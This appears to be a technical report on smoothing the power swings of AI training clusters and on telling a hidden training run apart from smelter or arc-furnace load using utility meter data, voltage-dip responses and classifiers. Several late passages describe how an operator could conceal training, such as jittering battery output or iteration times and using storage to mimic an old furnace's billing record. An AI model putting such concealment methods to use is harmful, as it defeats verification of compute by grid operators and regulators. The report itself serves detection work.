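Choukse and colleagues describe limits on how fast a load may rise, how fast it may fall, and how far it may move within fractions of a second (the "dynamic power range"). A utility may also cap fluctuation at frequencies that could set off a resonance. In their example, at most 20 percent of the fluctuation's energy may fall between 0.1 and 20 Hz. An unsmoothed training run would exceed that limit, because most of its fluctuation energy lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

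Ramp limits exist because power stations change their output slowly. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 0.5 MW per second for a modern 200 MW gas turbine. It compares this with a power trace for a 40 MW training cluster, whose load fell at up to 193.7 MW per second, nearly 400 times as fast, when a fault stopped the job.

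Alberta has gone further than most places in writing rules for these loads. AESO (2026), which operates the province's grid, issued a guide in June to its connection requirements for data centers on the transmission network. Its industry consultation page, *Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres*, lists steep ramps and intermittent load among the reasons for the rules. Jensen and colleagues report that the August 2025 draft of the requirements limited how much of its contracted capacity a data center could add or drop per second. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) reports that some utilities elsewhere also set ramp limits. Krajacic and colleagues suggest stricter limits at sensitive points on the grid, since operators know where the large data centers are.

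Load swings are risky at frequencies where the grid's own machinery tends to oscillate. Distant groups of generators can swing against each other below about 1 Hz, and neighboring generators can do the same between 1 and 2.5 Hz. From about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the shaft of a large steam turbine can twist back and forth, which may eventually crack it. A load that pushes repeatedly at one of these frequencies can build up a much larger oscillation than a single push of the same size would cause.

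Choukse and colleagues illustrate the danger with an incident in January 2019, when an unstable generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation with a source of about 200 MW until the unit went out of service. They say it caused no serious disruption. *EasyRider* describes what appears to be the same event as an oscillating load that damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Because the accounts conflict on both the cause and the harm, the incident is better evidence that oscillations can travel far than that they have damaged equipment.

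Operators lose money from the swings even where no utility complains. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that operators often cap the GPUs' maximum power until they trust a job's load shape, which slows training or raises prices. If smoothing lowers a rack's peak, the operator can also fit more racks under the same power limit.

### Dummy loads

A dummy load fills the trough in each iteration with extra computation. The electricity it wastes depends on the trough's depth and duration. If the load of the 100 MW site falls to 60 MW for a quarter of each iteration, filling the trough adds 10 MW to an average of 90 MW, or 11 percent. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $8.8 million a year. If the exchange takes only 5 percent of the iteration, the extra energy is about 2 percent.

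Choukse and colleagues built a program of this kind, called Firefly. It reads each GPU's activity counters every millisecond and, when activity drops below a set level, starts matrix multiplications whose results are not used. Running a useful lower-priority job instead would waste less, but the GPU would have to save and restore that job's state at every switch, which takes time.

Timing is the hard part for Firefly. GPU power falls when the computing tasks end, which may not be when the GPUs begin to exchange results, so Firefly can't rely on the exchange as its signal to start. The more reliable of the GPU's built-in readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, too slowly for a load that swings 20 times a second. The counters also don't distinguish the training job's work from Firefly's own multiplications, so Firefly has to pause regularly to check.

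Firefly could raise a GPU's draw to its rated power while slowing training by less than 5 percent, or at most about a day on a three-week run. Firefly also occupied many CPU cores. The dummy load and the training job share one session on the GPU, so a crash in one can bring down the other. A cloud company that rents out its GPUs would need its customers' cooperation to run the program, and might have to retune it whenever their jobs changed.

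Oracle uses a similar program with a faster sensor. The program sends the GPU tiny tasks and measures how long they take to come back. If they come back quickly, the GPU is idle, and the program adds dummy work. If they come back very slowly, the dummy work is delaying the training job, and the program withdraws it at once, without the regular pauses that Firefly needs. In Oracle's example, each reading combines 100 of these tasks and takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, so the program can react within about 5 milliseconds.

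This method measures how busy the GPU is, not how many watts it draws, and Oracle has to calibrate it for each type of machine. The company says that training slows only minimally but gives no figure. Its published graph of the smoothing comes from a synthetic workload.

Google changed the software that prepares programs for its AI chips, called TPUs. It reported that a well-tuned version reduced the size of the power fluctuations by 47 percent, according to Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*.

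### Power floors

With a power floor, the chip's own power controller provides the dummy load. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can set how fast the GPU's power may rise and fall, the minimum it draws during a job, and how long it stays at that minimum after the work stops. The controller responds much faster than software that monitors the GPU from outside, and the training job doesn't have to share its session with another program.

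Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200 hardware with a program that switched sharply between high and low power, setting the floor at 65 percent of the GPU's rated power. They tested a 90 percent floor only in Microsoft's power simulator, using the trace they had recorded from a real training job, and it raised energy use by 10.5 percent. If the GPUs alternated cleanly between full power and a fifth of it, that increase would mean they spent about 13 percent of the time at the lower level.

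Even at the highest setting, GPU power can still swing by at least 20 percent of its rated value, because the floor can't go above 90 percent and the cap on brief peaks can't go below 110 percent. At the 100 MW site, where the GPUs draw 50 MW at full power, that is a swing of 10 MW, compared with about 40 MW without the floor. It would be nearer 5 MW if the servers' power supplies absorbed the brief peaks. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that limits a 100 MW job to swings of 10 MW. The GB200 feature can't meet that limit alone, and they suggest adding a program like Firefly.

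Sources disagree about how long the smoothing feature lasts. The extra heat and use wear it out, and the GB200 has a built-in counter to track this. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but say real use will show whether they are right. Oracle says the smoothing features in "some newer NVIDIA racks" last one to two years, depending on use, and does not consider them a long-term solution. Oracle gave this estimate while explaining why it had written its own software, and it didn't name the racks.

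Burning power to smooth the load is much cheaper at the end of a job than in every iteration. Suppose the GPUs at the 100 MW site stop work and the operator lowers their draw by 40 MW at 2 MW per second. The ramp takes 20 seconds and wastes about 110 kilowatt-hours, or $11 at the price used above. Burning 60 MW to hold the load up through a ten-minute failure would waste 10 megawatt-hours, or about $1,000. Job endings and failures are rare, whereas a two-second iteration repeats about 16 million times a year.

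### How much storage a swing needs

Storage avoids the waste by saving energy during the trough and returning it during the peak. The energy capacity it needs is the power it absorbs multiplied by the charging time.

The example load from the section on instruments swings between 50 and 100 MW. If it spends one second at each level and switches instantly between them, storage can hold the grid draw at the 75 MW average by absorbing 25 MW for one second and releasing 25 MW for the next. That is 25 megajoules each way, or about 7 kilowatt-hours, roughly a tenth of the capacity of an electric car's battery.

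| Event | Power into or out of storage | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW swing, ten cycles a second | 25 MW | 0.05 seconds | 0.35 kWh |
| 50 MW swing, one-second halves | 25 MW | 1 second | 7 kWh |
| 50 MW swing, ten-second halves | 25 MW | 10 seconds | 69 kWh |
| 40 MW checkpoint dip | 40 MW | 30 seconds | 330 kWh |
| 60 MW drop after a failure | 60 MW | 10 minutes | 10,000 kWh |
| 60 MW drop between jobs | 60 MW | 8 hours | 480,000 kWh |

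Storage must absorb 1,440 times as much energy during the ten-minute drop as during half a cycle of the one-second swing. Fast swings need little capacity because the storage absorbs and releases the same few kilowatt-hours repeatedly. In a long outage, it must absorb all the energy that the GPUs are not using. It is then full and must release that energy before it can cover another outage. At 5 MW, releasing 10 megawatt-hours would take two hours.

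Storage must deliver enough power as well as hold enough energy. Capacitors can charge and discharge almost instantly but hold little energy. Batteries hold much more, but their discharge rate is limited. The cells in the *EasyRider* prototype can discharge at up to 2.4 times their capacity per hour, so a 25 MW battery of such cells would hold about 10 megawatt-hours, some 1,500 times what the one-second swing requires. An operator who buys batteries for fast swings therefore also gets several minutes of storage, but every further hour of a 60 MW outage requires another 60 megawatt-hours.

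Meeting a ramp limit takes far less storage than holding the load level. Jensen and colleagues derive the amount for a control rule that lets the draw from the grid drift toward the new load at a rate set by one number, ω. After a drop of ΔP, the storage absorbs

E = ΔP / ω

and the draw never changes faster than ω × ΔP. If ω is 0.1 per second, a 60 MW drop reaches the grid as a decline that starts at 6 MW per second and is mostly over after 30 seconds. The storage absorbs 600 megajoules, or 167 kilowatt-hours, one-sixtieth of what it would need to hide the drop for ten minutes. The formula gives the smallest possible storage. If the operator wants to use only a tenth of the battery's capacity, to make it last longer, the battery must be ten times larger.

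### Storage in the rack

Choukse and colleagues favor putting storage in the racks, which already convert alternating current into the direct current that batteries and capacitors need. Smoothing there also protects the equipment between the rack and the grid connection point, and if one unit fails, only one rack's swings get through. A single large battery could average out differences between racks, but those differences are very small in synchronized training.

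NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU. The capacitors take up about half the volume of the supply. If a GPU alternates between 1,000 and 200 watts, 65 joules could hold the draw at the 600-watt average for about a sixth of a second. A one-second trough would need 400 joules. *EasyRider* gives the useful limit of these capacitors as about 60 milliseconds.

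NVIDIA smooths slower changes by controlling how much power the GPUs draw. When a job starts, the system raises the GPUs' power cap in steps. When GPU power stays low, a built-in burner draws constant power while it waits for the work to resume, then tapers off. In a test on one power shelf in a GB200 rack, the new power supplies lowered peak draw by 30 percent during language model training and removed most of the rapid variation. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) calls rack-level storage "technically mature and effective" but warns that it adds new ways for a rack to fail and does not replace a site battery for changes that last minutes.

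*EasyRider*, built by Stanford engineers, is designed to make a rack meet a ramp limit without any signal from the software. A coil and capacitors filter out changes faster than about 4 Hz. A battery handles the slower ones, under the control rule described above with ω at 0.1 per second. Analog circuits run the battery, so a software fault can't stop the smoothing. Software only corrects drift in the battery's charge. In one test, it brought the charge from 62 percent back to 50 percent in about 20 minutes.

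Their prototype can supply 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what a modern AI rack draws. The researchers tested it with the normalized H100 trace from Choukse and colleagues and with the load of a server with two old GPUs training a small language model. The draw from the supply never changed by more than 10 percent of rated power per second, and fluctuations above 2 Hz stayed under the researchers' limit. Jensen and colleagues, from the same group, describe the prototype's circuits in detail and found that its measured output closely matched their formula.

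By the same formula, a 40 MW swing that reverses every second would shrink to about 2 MW, because the load reverses before the draw has changed much. Slower swings shrink less. The largest dips in the H100 trace came about 22 seconds apart, and a variation with that period would keep a third of its size.

The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, fitting racks that draw 70 MW, the share of a 100 MW site that Meta's plan would suggest, would cost about $25 million before labor and installation. That is less than the cost of filling the troughs for three years in the earlier example, at $8.8 million a year.

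*EasyRider* also reports that the prototype used 19 percent less energy than a dummy load on the same two-GPU server, and attributes much of the difference to the dummy load's warm-up. A run that lasts weeks would warm up only once, so the saving could be quite different.

The prototype's battery has to be large enough for the rack's peak power, so the constant cycling needed for smoothing uses less than 1 percent of its capacity. A model of battery aging predicted that the battery would last about 60 years with the H100 trace and about ten with a harsher one. Jensen and colleagues still call for more experiments on battery lifetime.

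### Storage for the whole site

Data centers have backup batteries, but Lyu, Du and colleagues write that these typically last minutes and are not meant for repeated smoothing. A separate battery at the site's substation has more room, but it relies on load readings from a distant meter, which take time to arrive.

Lyu, Du and colleagues, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, simulated the effect of this delay on a 300 MW battery. The battery copies the measured load current in reverse to cancel it. If the signal arrives 10 milliseconds late on a 60 Hz grid, it is 216 degrees behind, more than half a cycle, and the battery's current no longer lines up with the load. With a delay of 9 to 11 milliseconds, the basic controller could not smooth the load effectively. The researchers then added a predictor, which shifts the delayed wave forward in time and estimates its present size from its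 recent trend.

With the predictor, the swing at the connection shrank from 375 to 47 MW (87.5 percent), and the fastest ramp fell from 372 to 21 MW per second. Fluctuation between 0.1 and 5 Hz fell by 95 percent, but it grew by 24 percent between 10 and 30 Hz and almost tenfold between 30 and 60 Hz. The load had very little energy above 10 Hz, so total fluctuation still fell by 95 percent, but the battery would have made conditions worse for a turbine shaft that resonates at those frequencies. With a delay of about 20 milliseconds, the swing fell by 80 percent.

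Earlier results for site batteries were weaker. Lyu, Du and colleagues cite one source's estimate that a battery of this general type can remove 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuation, depending on the grid. They also cite a manufacturer's report of a 70 percent reduction at an actual installation.

A battery responds more slowly than a capacitor, and several designs combine the two. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates a 50 MW site with a 30 MW, 7 MWh battery and a 15 MW, 0.05 MWh bank of supercapacitors. At full power the battery would last 14 minutes and the supercapacitors 12 seconds. A filter sends the slow part of the fluctuation to the battery and the fast part to the supercapacitors. A small neural network then corrects both, using a preview of the load 0.64 seconds ahead.

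In a simulation of the northeastern United States grid with seven such sites, the frequency swing of the worst-affected generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz. The simulated controller had a perfect preview, which a real one could not count on. The grid model also left out the automatic controls that power stations use to respond to frequency changes.

Some designs target the frequencies the grid is most sensitive to. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) adds a control that damps load changes near the grid's natural frequency. Because that frequency can change as power stations and lines go in and out of service, *Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation* (2026) uses a controller that estimates it from measurements. When the frequency moved from 0.50 to 1.35 Hz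 in simulation, a controller tuned to 0.50 Hz no longer matched it. The adaptive controller retuned itself after a delay and reduced the targeted part of the power swing by 77 percent compared with the fixed controller.

Storage can also go into the kind of compensator that steel mills use. An ordinary STATCOM holds very little energy, as the furnace simulation in the previous section showed. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (Bana, Zakkia and colleagues, 2026) models a STATCOM with supercapacitors, which can correct active and reactive power together. Its control function, adapted from flicker compensators for arc furnaces, handles load changes faster than 0.01 Hz and leaves slower ones to the grid, since a lower cutoff would require more storage. Bana, Zakkia and their colleagues all work for Hitachi Energy, which makes such equipment.

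In their flicker test, about 40 percent of the load varied at 7 Hz. The compensator reduced Pst from about 2.6, roughly the level that Sharma measured at an American arc furnace during early melting, to within the planning limit of 0.8. The test is severe because 7 Hz is close to the frequency at which flicker is most visible, and a training load has most of its energy at lower frequencies. The compensator also damped a 5 Hz oscillation between the data center and a weak grid. The researchers assumed a large energy store, matched to the data center's rated load, and did not look for the smallest one that would work.

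### What has reached hardware and what is in service

Most of the designs published in 2026 exist only as simulations.

| Method | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly dummy load | GPUs | Less than 5% slowdown |
| GB200 power floor | GB200 hardware at 65%; simulator at 90% | 10.5% more energy at 90% |
| GB300 capacitors | A power shelf in one rack | 30% lower peak |
| *EasyRider* and active filter | 10-kilowatt prototype | Ramps within 10% of rated power per second |
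| You and colleagues, battery and supercapacitors | Simulation | Worst generator swing 91% smaller |
| Lyu, Du and colleagues, battery with delayed signal | Simulation | Swing 87.5% smaller |
| Bana and colleagues, storage-backed STATCOM | Simulation | Pst from about 2.6 to within 0.8 |

The methods in use are mainly the ones closest to the chip. Oracle says it has adopted several approaches, including its dummy-load program, which it could introduce quickly on machines it already owned. NVIDIA includes the capacitors, the start-up power cap and the burner in the GB300, and also offers the new power supplies for GB200 racks. The GB200's power floor is a standard feature, but an operator has to choose to use it and pay for the extra electricity.

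Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage to smooth the power swings from iterations, and power floors or dummy loads to cover starts, stops and any time the storage runs out. Larger sites would add a site battery. They also propose a monitoring system that checks the data center's power for dangerous frequencies and, if the other measures fail, slows the job or disconnects circuits.

NVIDIA measured its smoothing on one power shelf, and Oracle's graph shows GPU power, so neither result shows how well the smoothing works at a whole site's grid connection point.

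## Telling training from smelter and furnace load, before and after smoothing

Power swings are the best-known difference between a training load and the load of a smelter or steelworks, and smoothing is meant to reduce them. An engineer looking for a hidden training run can use other differences, several of which appear in ordinary billing-meter data.

### Eight features and the instruments they need

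| Feature | AI training | Potline | Arc furnace | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor, from 15-minute readings | Close to 1 while one large job runs | 0.95 to 0.98 | About 0.75 for one furnace | Interval meter |
| Batch rhythm | Iterations of about a second to tens of seconds | None | Heats of about an hour | Synchrophasor unit for iterations, interval meter for heats |
| Fast fluctuation | Regular, mostly 0.2 to 3 Hz | Very small | Irregular, up to about 25 Hz | Synchrophasor unit or continuous fault recorder |
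| Active and reactive power | Mainly active power swings | Both steady | Both swing, reactive power often more | Synchrophasor unit |
| Harmonics | Depend on the server power supplies | Nearly constant, with steps during repairs | Change from cycle to cycle | Power-quality monitor |
| Phase balance | Even, if racks are spread evenly | Even | Uneven and changing | Power-quality monitor |
| Outdoor temperature | Load rises in hot weather | Little or no link | Little or no link | Interval meter and weather records |
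| Growth | Blocks of several megawatts | One cell at a time | Near full power from the first heats | Interval meter |

The load varies with temperature because of cooling. In Meta's plan, cooling takes about 11 percent of the site's power, or about 11 MW at the 100 MW site. If a hot afternoon raised that by a third, the load would rise by 3.6 MW, several times the ordinary variation of a potline this size. The rise would be smaller at a site in a cool climate.

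Load grows differently at data centers and smelters because they start up differently. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, by Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues at Dominion, describes abrupt steps in data-center load during commissioning and expansion. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards, so the block of load behind each would add nearly 3 MW. Workers restarting a smelter potline bring its cells into service one after another over weeks, and on the 100 MW line each cell adds about 0.6 MW.

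### Chips at a smelter's connection

If the utility has only a billing meter, a training run is easier to hide at a smelter than at a steelworks. During one long job, its 15-minute readings would be almost as flat as a potline's, with small deviations of similar size. A checkpoint lowers one reading by about 1 MW, and an anode effect on a 100 MW line raises one by about 0.6 MW.

Long interruptions are much more revealing. A potline can go without power for three hours at most before it freezes, and restarting it then takes weeks or months. GPUs can stand idle for a day and return to full load within minutes. If the site's load dropped from nearly 100 MW to 39 MW for eight hours between jobs and then went straight back up, an ordinary potline could not have produced that record. The 39 MW level also suggests a data center, because an idle one still runs its cooling and servers, while a potline's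 cells are in series, so an interruption takes the whole line close to zero.

One such gap in the billing data, which utilities keep for years, would be good evidence that the site had stopped making aluminum. It would not show that the site was training a model, since a bitcoin mine can stop and restart just as easily.

A synchrophasor unit could show the iteration rhythm itself, and a short calculation gives an idea of how small a rhythm it could detect. Random variation contains a little of every frequency. If a record has N readings that vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of σ, the apparent amplitude at any one frequency averages

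σ × √(π/N)

Ten minutes at 30 reports a second gives 18,000 readings. With that many readings, if the load otherwise varies by 1 MW, about as much as a potline's does, the background at each frequency is 13 kW. The unsmoothed training load has an amplitude of 4 to 25 MW at 0.5 Hz, depending on how long the GPUs spend exchanging results. That is at least 300 times the background.

In real data, successive readings are correlated and most variation is slow, so the background at 0.5 Hz could be higher or lower than this. The length of the iterations may also vary. A 1 percent variation would spread the energy at 0.5 Hz over a band about three times as wide as the smallest frequency difference a ten-minute record can resolve, which would lower the peak. Both effects are much smaller than a factor of 300.

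Another test uses the voltage changes, each up to about 1 percent, that occur when utility operators switch capacitor banks or change transformer taps. If a potline's rectifiers keep their settings for a moment, a 1 percent drop in voltage lowers the current by about 2 percent, because part of the cell voltage goes to the chemical reaction and doesn't change. The power falls by about 3 percent, or 3 MW on the 100 MW line, until the controls restore the current. A data center's load would hardly move, because server power supplies hold their power nearly constant when the voltage changes slightly. An engineer could average the load over a minute before and after many such operations and look for the step. The absence of a step is weaker evidence than its presence, because fast rectifier controls might correct the current too quickly for the step to show.

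### Chips at a steelworks' connection

If chips replaced an arc furnace, the billing record would change immediately. Readings that used to jump between 39 and 100 MW would settle near 90 MW, and the load factor would rise from about 0.75 to nearly 1. The utility wouldn't need a fast instrument to tell that the furnace had gone. But a furnace with continuous charging, an inference center or a bitcoin mine could also produce a flat record.

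A steelworks probably has a power-quality monitor, which would add more evidence that the arc was gone. Reactive power would stop swinging, the three phases would carry nearly equal currents, and short-term flicker severity (Pst) would fall toward its background level. These changes all follow from removing the arc, so they don't identify the load that replaced it. Evidence about that load would have to come from a continuous record with many values per training iteration.

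Training is harder to identify when a furnace still runs at the same site. Suppose the site has a 50 MW furnace and 50 MW of computing load. The furnace's 15-minute readings would range from about 20 to 50 MW, and adding 45 MW for the chips would bring the total to 65 to 95 MW. That record, with a load factor of about 0.87, could also come from a steel shop that runs its ladle furnace between heats.

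A fast record could still separate the two loads. Suppose the furnace's active power varies with a standard deviation of 10 MW while it melts. If that variation were spread evenly from 0 to 15 Hz, the range the synchrophasor unit can follow, the background at each frequency in ten minutes of data would be about 130 kW. If it were all below 1.5 Hz, the background would be about 420 kW. The chips at this half-size installation would produce an amplitude of 2 to 13 MW at 0.5 Hz, well above either figure. They would stand out even though the furnace fluctuates more, because their energy falls on a few frequencies while the furnace's is spread over thousands.

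A rolling mill also draws power in a regular rhythm, with a burst each time a slab passes through, so a regular rhythm does not prove that a load is training. Rolling mills are common at steelworks, and an analyst would need to know whether a site's old mill was still running. Timing would help tell the two apart, since a mill's rhythm changes with the product and stops between slabs, while one training job may keep nearly the same iteration time for weeks.

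### Two comparisons with steel mills

People who work with these loads disagree about how similar they are. Bashir and colleagues cite a Texas RE official, identified by Utility Dive as Penny, who said that the load patterns of AI data centers "reminded me of a steel mill". Penny was contrasting them with the flat load of traditional data centers, and was concerned that grid operators would have to manage sharp swings and control voltage.

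In *The Power Problem Behind AI*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, Benson and Surbella call an arc furnace's consumption "staggered and predictable". They write that a steelworks can tell the utility when it plans to start the furnace, which then stays on for an expected time. Processors in a training center start and stop together with no such warning. Benson and Surbella work for Emerson, an automation company, and their article recommends batteries and control systems as the remedy.

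Penny compares the size and speed of the ramps, and the evidence supports the comparison. Benson and Surbella are right about schedules, but their claim that a furnace ramps up less abruptly fits poorly with how an arc behaves. In the earlier Austrian example, losing the arcs would remove 41 MW within a few cycles.

For identifying the load, the relevant predictability is within a training job or furnace heat. Each training iteration looks much like the one before, while a furnace's power in any particular second of a heat is close to random. This is almost the reverse of the predictability Benson and Surbella describe. A furnace follows a production schedule, but a dispatcher cannot know when a training job will fail. NERC groups data centers, cryptocurrency mines and arc furnaces together as large loads, which makes sense for grid planning but does not help an engineer tell them apart.

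### What smoothing changes

Batteries, capacitors and power floors reduce the swings enough to satisfy a utility, but hiding the rhythm takes a much larger reduction. The table applies the previous section's results to the 100 MW site, starting from the case where the GPUs spend half of each two-second iteration exchanging results. It assumes that each method works as well on the swing the others leave as it does on the full swing.

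| Smoothing | Amplitude left at 0.5 Hz |
|---|---|
| None | 25 MW |
| GB200 power floor at its highest setting | 6 MW |
| Rack batteries under the *EasyRider* rule | 0.8 MW |
| Power floor and rack batteries | 0.2 MW |
| Power floor, rack batteries and a site battery | 0.025 MW |

On the quiet connection at an old smelter, where the background is 13 kW, the rhythm would still stand out after the operator had installed both a power floor and rack batteries. Adding a site battery would reduce it to only about twice the background in ten minutes of data, and an analyst would need a longer record and steady iterations to be sure. The installation beside a working 50 MW furnace has half as many chips, so the power floor and rack batteries would reduce the amplitude there to roughly 0.1 MW. That is below the furnace's background, so they could hide a run.

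These figures are optimistic for the operator because they are scaled up from a small prototype and a simulation. The simulated site battery also added fluctuation above 10 Hz, so smoothing can leave traces of its own. But an operator trying to hide could add small random changes to the battery's output or to the length of each iteration, which would spread the remaining energy over many frequencies. Utilities do not ask for such changes, and varying the iterations would slow training somewhat.

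The other features change much less:

- **Load factor:** Storage brings it slightly closer to 1, which makes the site look more like a potline and less like a furnace.
- **Gaps between jobs:** A 60 MW drop lasting eight hours needs 480 megawatt-hours of storage, so a gap of that length would stay in the billing record unless the operator ran dummy loads throughout.
- **Reactive power, harmonics and phase balance:** Site batteries connect through converters of their own, which add some harmonics. Nothing about them reproduces the uneven phases and reactive swings of an arc furnace unless the operator programs them to.
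- **Temperature:** Rack storage has no effect on the cooling load. A site battery could level a 3.6 MW afternoon rise, but it would need to supply that power for several hours.
- **Growth:** Each new block of servers adds to the average load, which storage cannot change for more than a few hours.

An operator could also use storage to imitate the old plant. To copy the billing record of the 55-minute heat in the arc-furnace example, the site would run its chips at a steady 75 MW and use a battery to supply 67 MW whenever the imaginary furnace was off. The longest such period is ten minutes, so the battery would deliver about 11 MWh, but at the discharge rate of *EasyRider*'s cells it would need a capacity of about 28 MWh. It would repeat this cycle about 26 times a day and wear out quickly. The imitation would pass a check of the billing data, but a power-quality monitor would detect none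 of the flicker that a real furnace produces. Copying a potline would be easier, because the chips' average load is already flat.

### How each load responds to a voltage dip

A fault on a transmission line lowers every nearby customer's voltage for a few hundredths of a second, until breakers isolate the line. Each customer's equipment reacts to the dip in its own way. The dip can also trigger fault recorders, which otherwise rarely capture a customer's load.

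The best documented case began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, when a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line failed. Automatic breakers tried several times to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the faults, and customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers.

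NERC identified three patterns in how the data centers responded:

1. Sites with battery-based backup supplies switched to the batteries and returned to the grid soon after the voltage recovered.
2. Sites with a rotary backup, in which a flywheel carries the load while a diesel engine starts, stayed off the grid until staff switched them back, usually by hand.
3. Some sites counted dips. If they detected a set number in a set time, typically three in one minute, they moved to backup power and stayed there until staff reconnected them.

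The counting scheme caused most of the loss. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. Part of a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's area. Breakers cleared the fault in two to three cycles but again tried to restore the line. In a presentation for the grid operator PJM, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) put the load loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM has experienced. The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. The first transfer also raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to leave the grid. Customers returned the load within 30 minutes.

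Dominion's preliminary timeline, in the same presentation, shows 2,970 MW of load dropping off at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. PJM's chart shows its load already down by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, before the second drop. Either the timeline or the chart is off by about a minute, and anyone matching a customer's reaction to a particular dip would have to resolve that first.

The lost load equaled about 60 percent of the combined peak load of the two northern Virginia data-center areas where Dominion located the transfers. The share that left may have been higher, because the areas were probably not both at their peak that morning. Still, a substantial amount of data-center load may have stayed on the grid, so an analyst who identified data centers by whether they left the grid during the fault could miss many of them.

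NERC's review doesn't cover smelters or arc furnaces, so their likely behavior has to be inferred from the physics. If the voltage on all three phases fell to 30 percent, a potline's rectifiers could deliver at most 30 percent of their normal power. The power would return with the voltage unless protective equipment had disconnected the rectifiers. An arc furnace would probably lose its arcs, and its operators would have to strike them again.

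In slow telemetry, these reactions can look much like a data center's. A data center on batteries may return to the grid almost as quickly as a potline. A potline can survive a 30-minute absence from the grid like the one in 2026, and furnaces are routinely off for that long. The counting scheme is the most distinctive of the three patterns, because nothing in a potline or an arc would make the load ride through two dips and disconnect at the third. An absence of more than three hours followed by an immediate return to full load would also rule out a potline, for the same reason that the gap between training jobs does.

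A clear response to a voltage dip identifies a site's backup supply but gives little evidence of what computing the site does. A training center and an inference center with the same backup equipment would leave the same record. The Virginia data centers run a large share of the world's internet services, and NERC did not report which of them were training models.

A fault could reveal more if it interrupted part of a training job. If some of the servers lost power, the others would have to wait for them, and the whole site's load would fall to its trough and stay there until the job restarted. According to a NERC guideline cited by Alalem Albustami and colleagues, a disturbance at one facility may also reduce demand at others that share its computing work. If the load at two distant sites dropped together, and only one had a voltage dip, a single job was probably running across both.

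Even with good recorders, it is difficult to work out why a load fell. Alalem Albustami and colleagues tested simulated facilities and found that the current remaining after a drop can help identify the cause. When every converter stopped drawing power from the grid, more than 99 percent of the remaining current was reactive, because the input filters stayed energized. When the servers had less work, the reactive share was 28 to 45 percent. This method did not work when only part of the facility disconnected. A smelter's filter banks could also stay energized after its rectifiers tripped, so its remaining current might be mostly reactive too.

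They also simulated a facility with ten separately protected sections, three of which disconnected. A change in computing work could imitate the disconnection to within 3 percent of the lost current. Their predictions of the facility's current were off by up to 22 percent in some tests, so a method based only on records from the connection point would have to be far more accurate than theirs to tell the two apart. They recommend combining those records with data from inside the facility, such as the power leaving the backup supplies, but an operator hiding a training run would have no reason to share that data.

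Dip response may also become less useful as utilities act on it. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large computing loads to stay on the grid during ordinary faults. Wharton expects a national minimum to become part of a reliability standard in 2027. A site that meets such a standard would no longer disconnect at the third dip. An unregistered site might not follow the standard, and its disconnection would attract more attention than it does now if every known data center in the region stayed connected.

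### Tests of classification

Two published studies come close to testing whether a computer can tell these loads apart, one using utility data and the other using data from the chips. Neither includes a smelter or an arc furnace, so neither tests the comparison that matters for detecting a hidden site.

Ghosh and colleagues used telemetry from 46 transformers at 12 substations in northern Virginia. The readings came about every 4 seconds, but at different moments for different transformers, so the researchers averaged them by the hour. They described each transformer by its hourly load over two summer days without switching events, its average daily range and its average daily variance. A clustering program then grouped the transformers by similarity, without using labels.

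The program found three groups. The researchers interpreted the flattest as very large data centers, typically drawing more than 100 MW, and the third as smaller or shared data centers. They interpreted the remaining group, whose daily range was more than five times that of the flattest, as homes and businesses. A second program divided the third group further. The paper gives no accuracy score against the customers' actual identities, and the researchers say this data can't be used to classify data-center types precisely, because one transformer can serve homes and several data centers together.

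Temperature proved less useful than the table of features might suggest. In summer, load and temperature correlated at 0.90 to 0.91 for the data-center groups and 0.96 for homes and businesses. In winter, the data-center correlation fell to about zero. The plotted summer days were a single weekend in August 2024, and over two days any load that peaks in the afternoon will correlate with temperature, even if temperature doesn't drive it. A summer correlation that disappears in winter might still distinguish a data center from a potline, which should show no correlation in either season, but this would need testing on a year of data.

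Hourly range and variance, the features that worked for Dominion, would also work poorly at a smelter. They separate flat loads from loads that follow people's daily routines, so a potline would probably be grouped with the largest data centers.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used much better data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements a second from each GPU, including its power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at identifying whether a run was training. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work.

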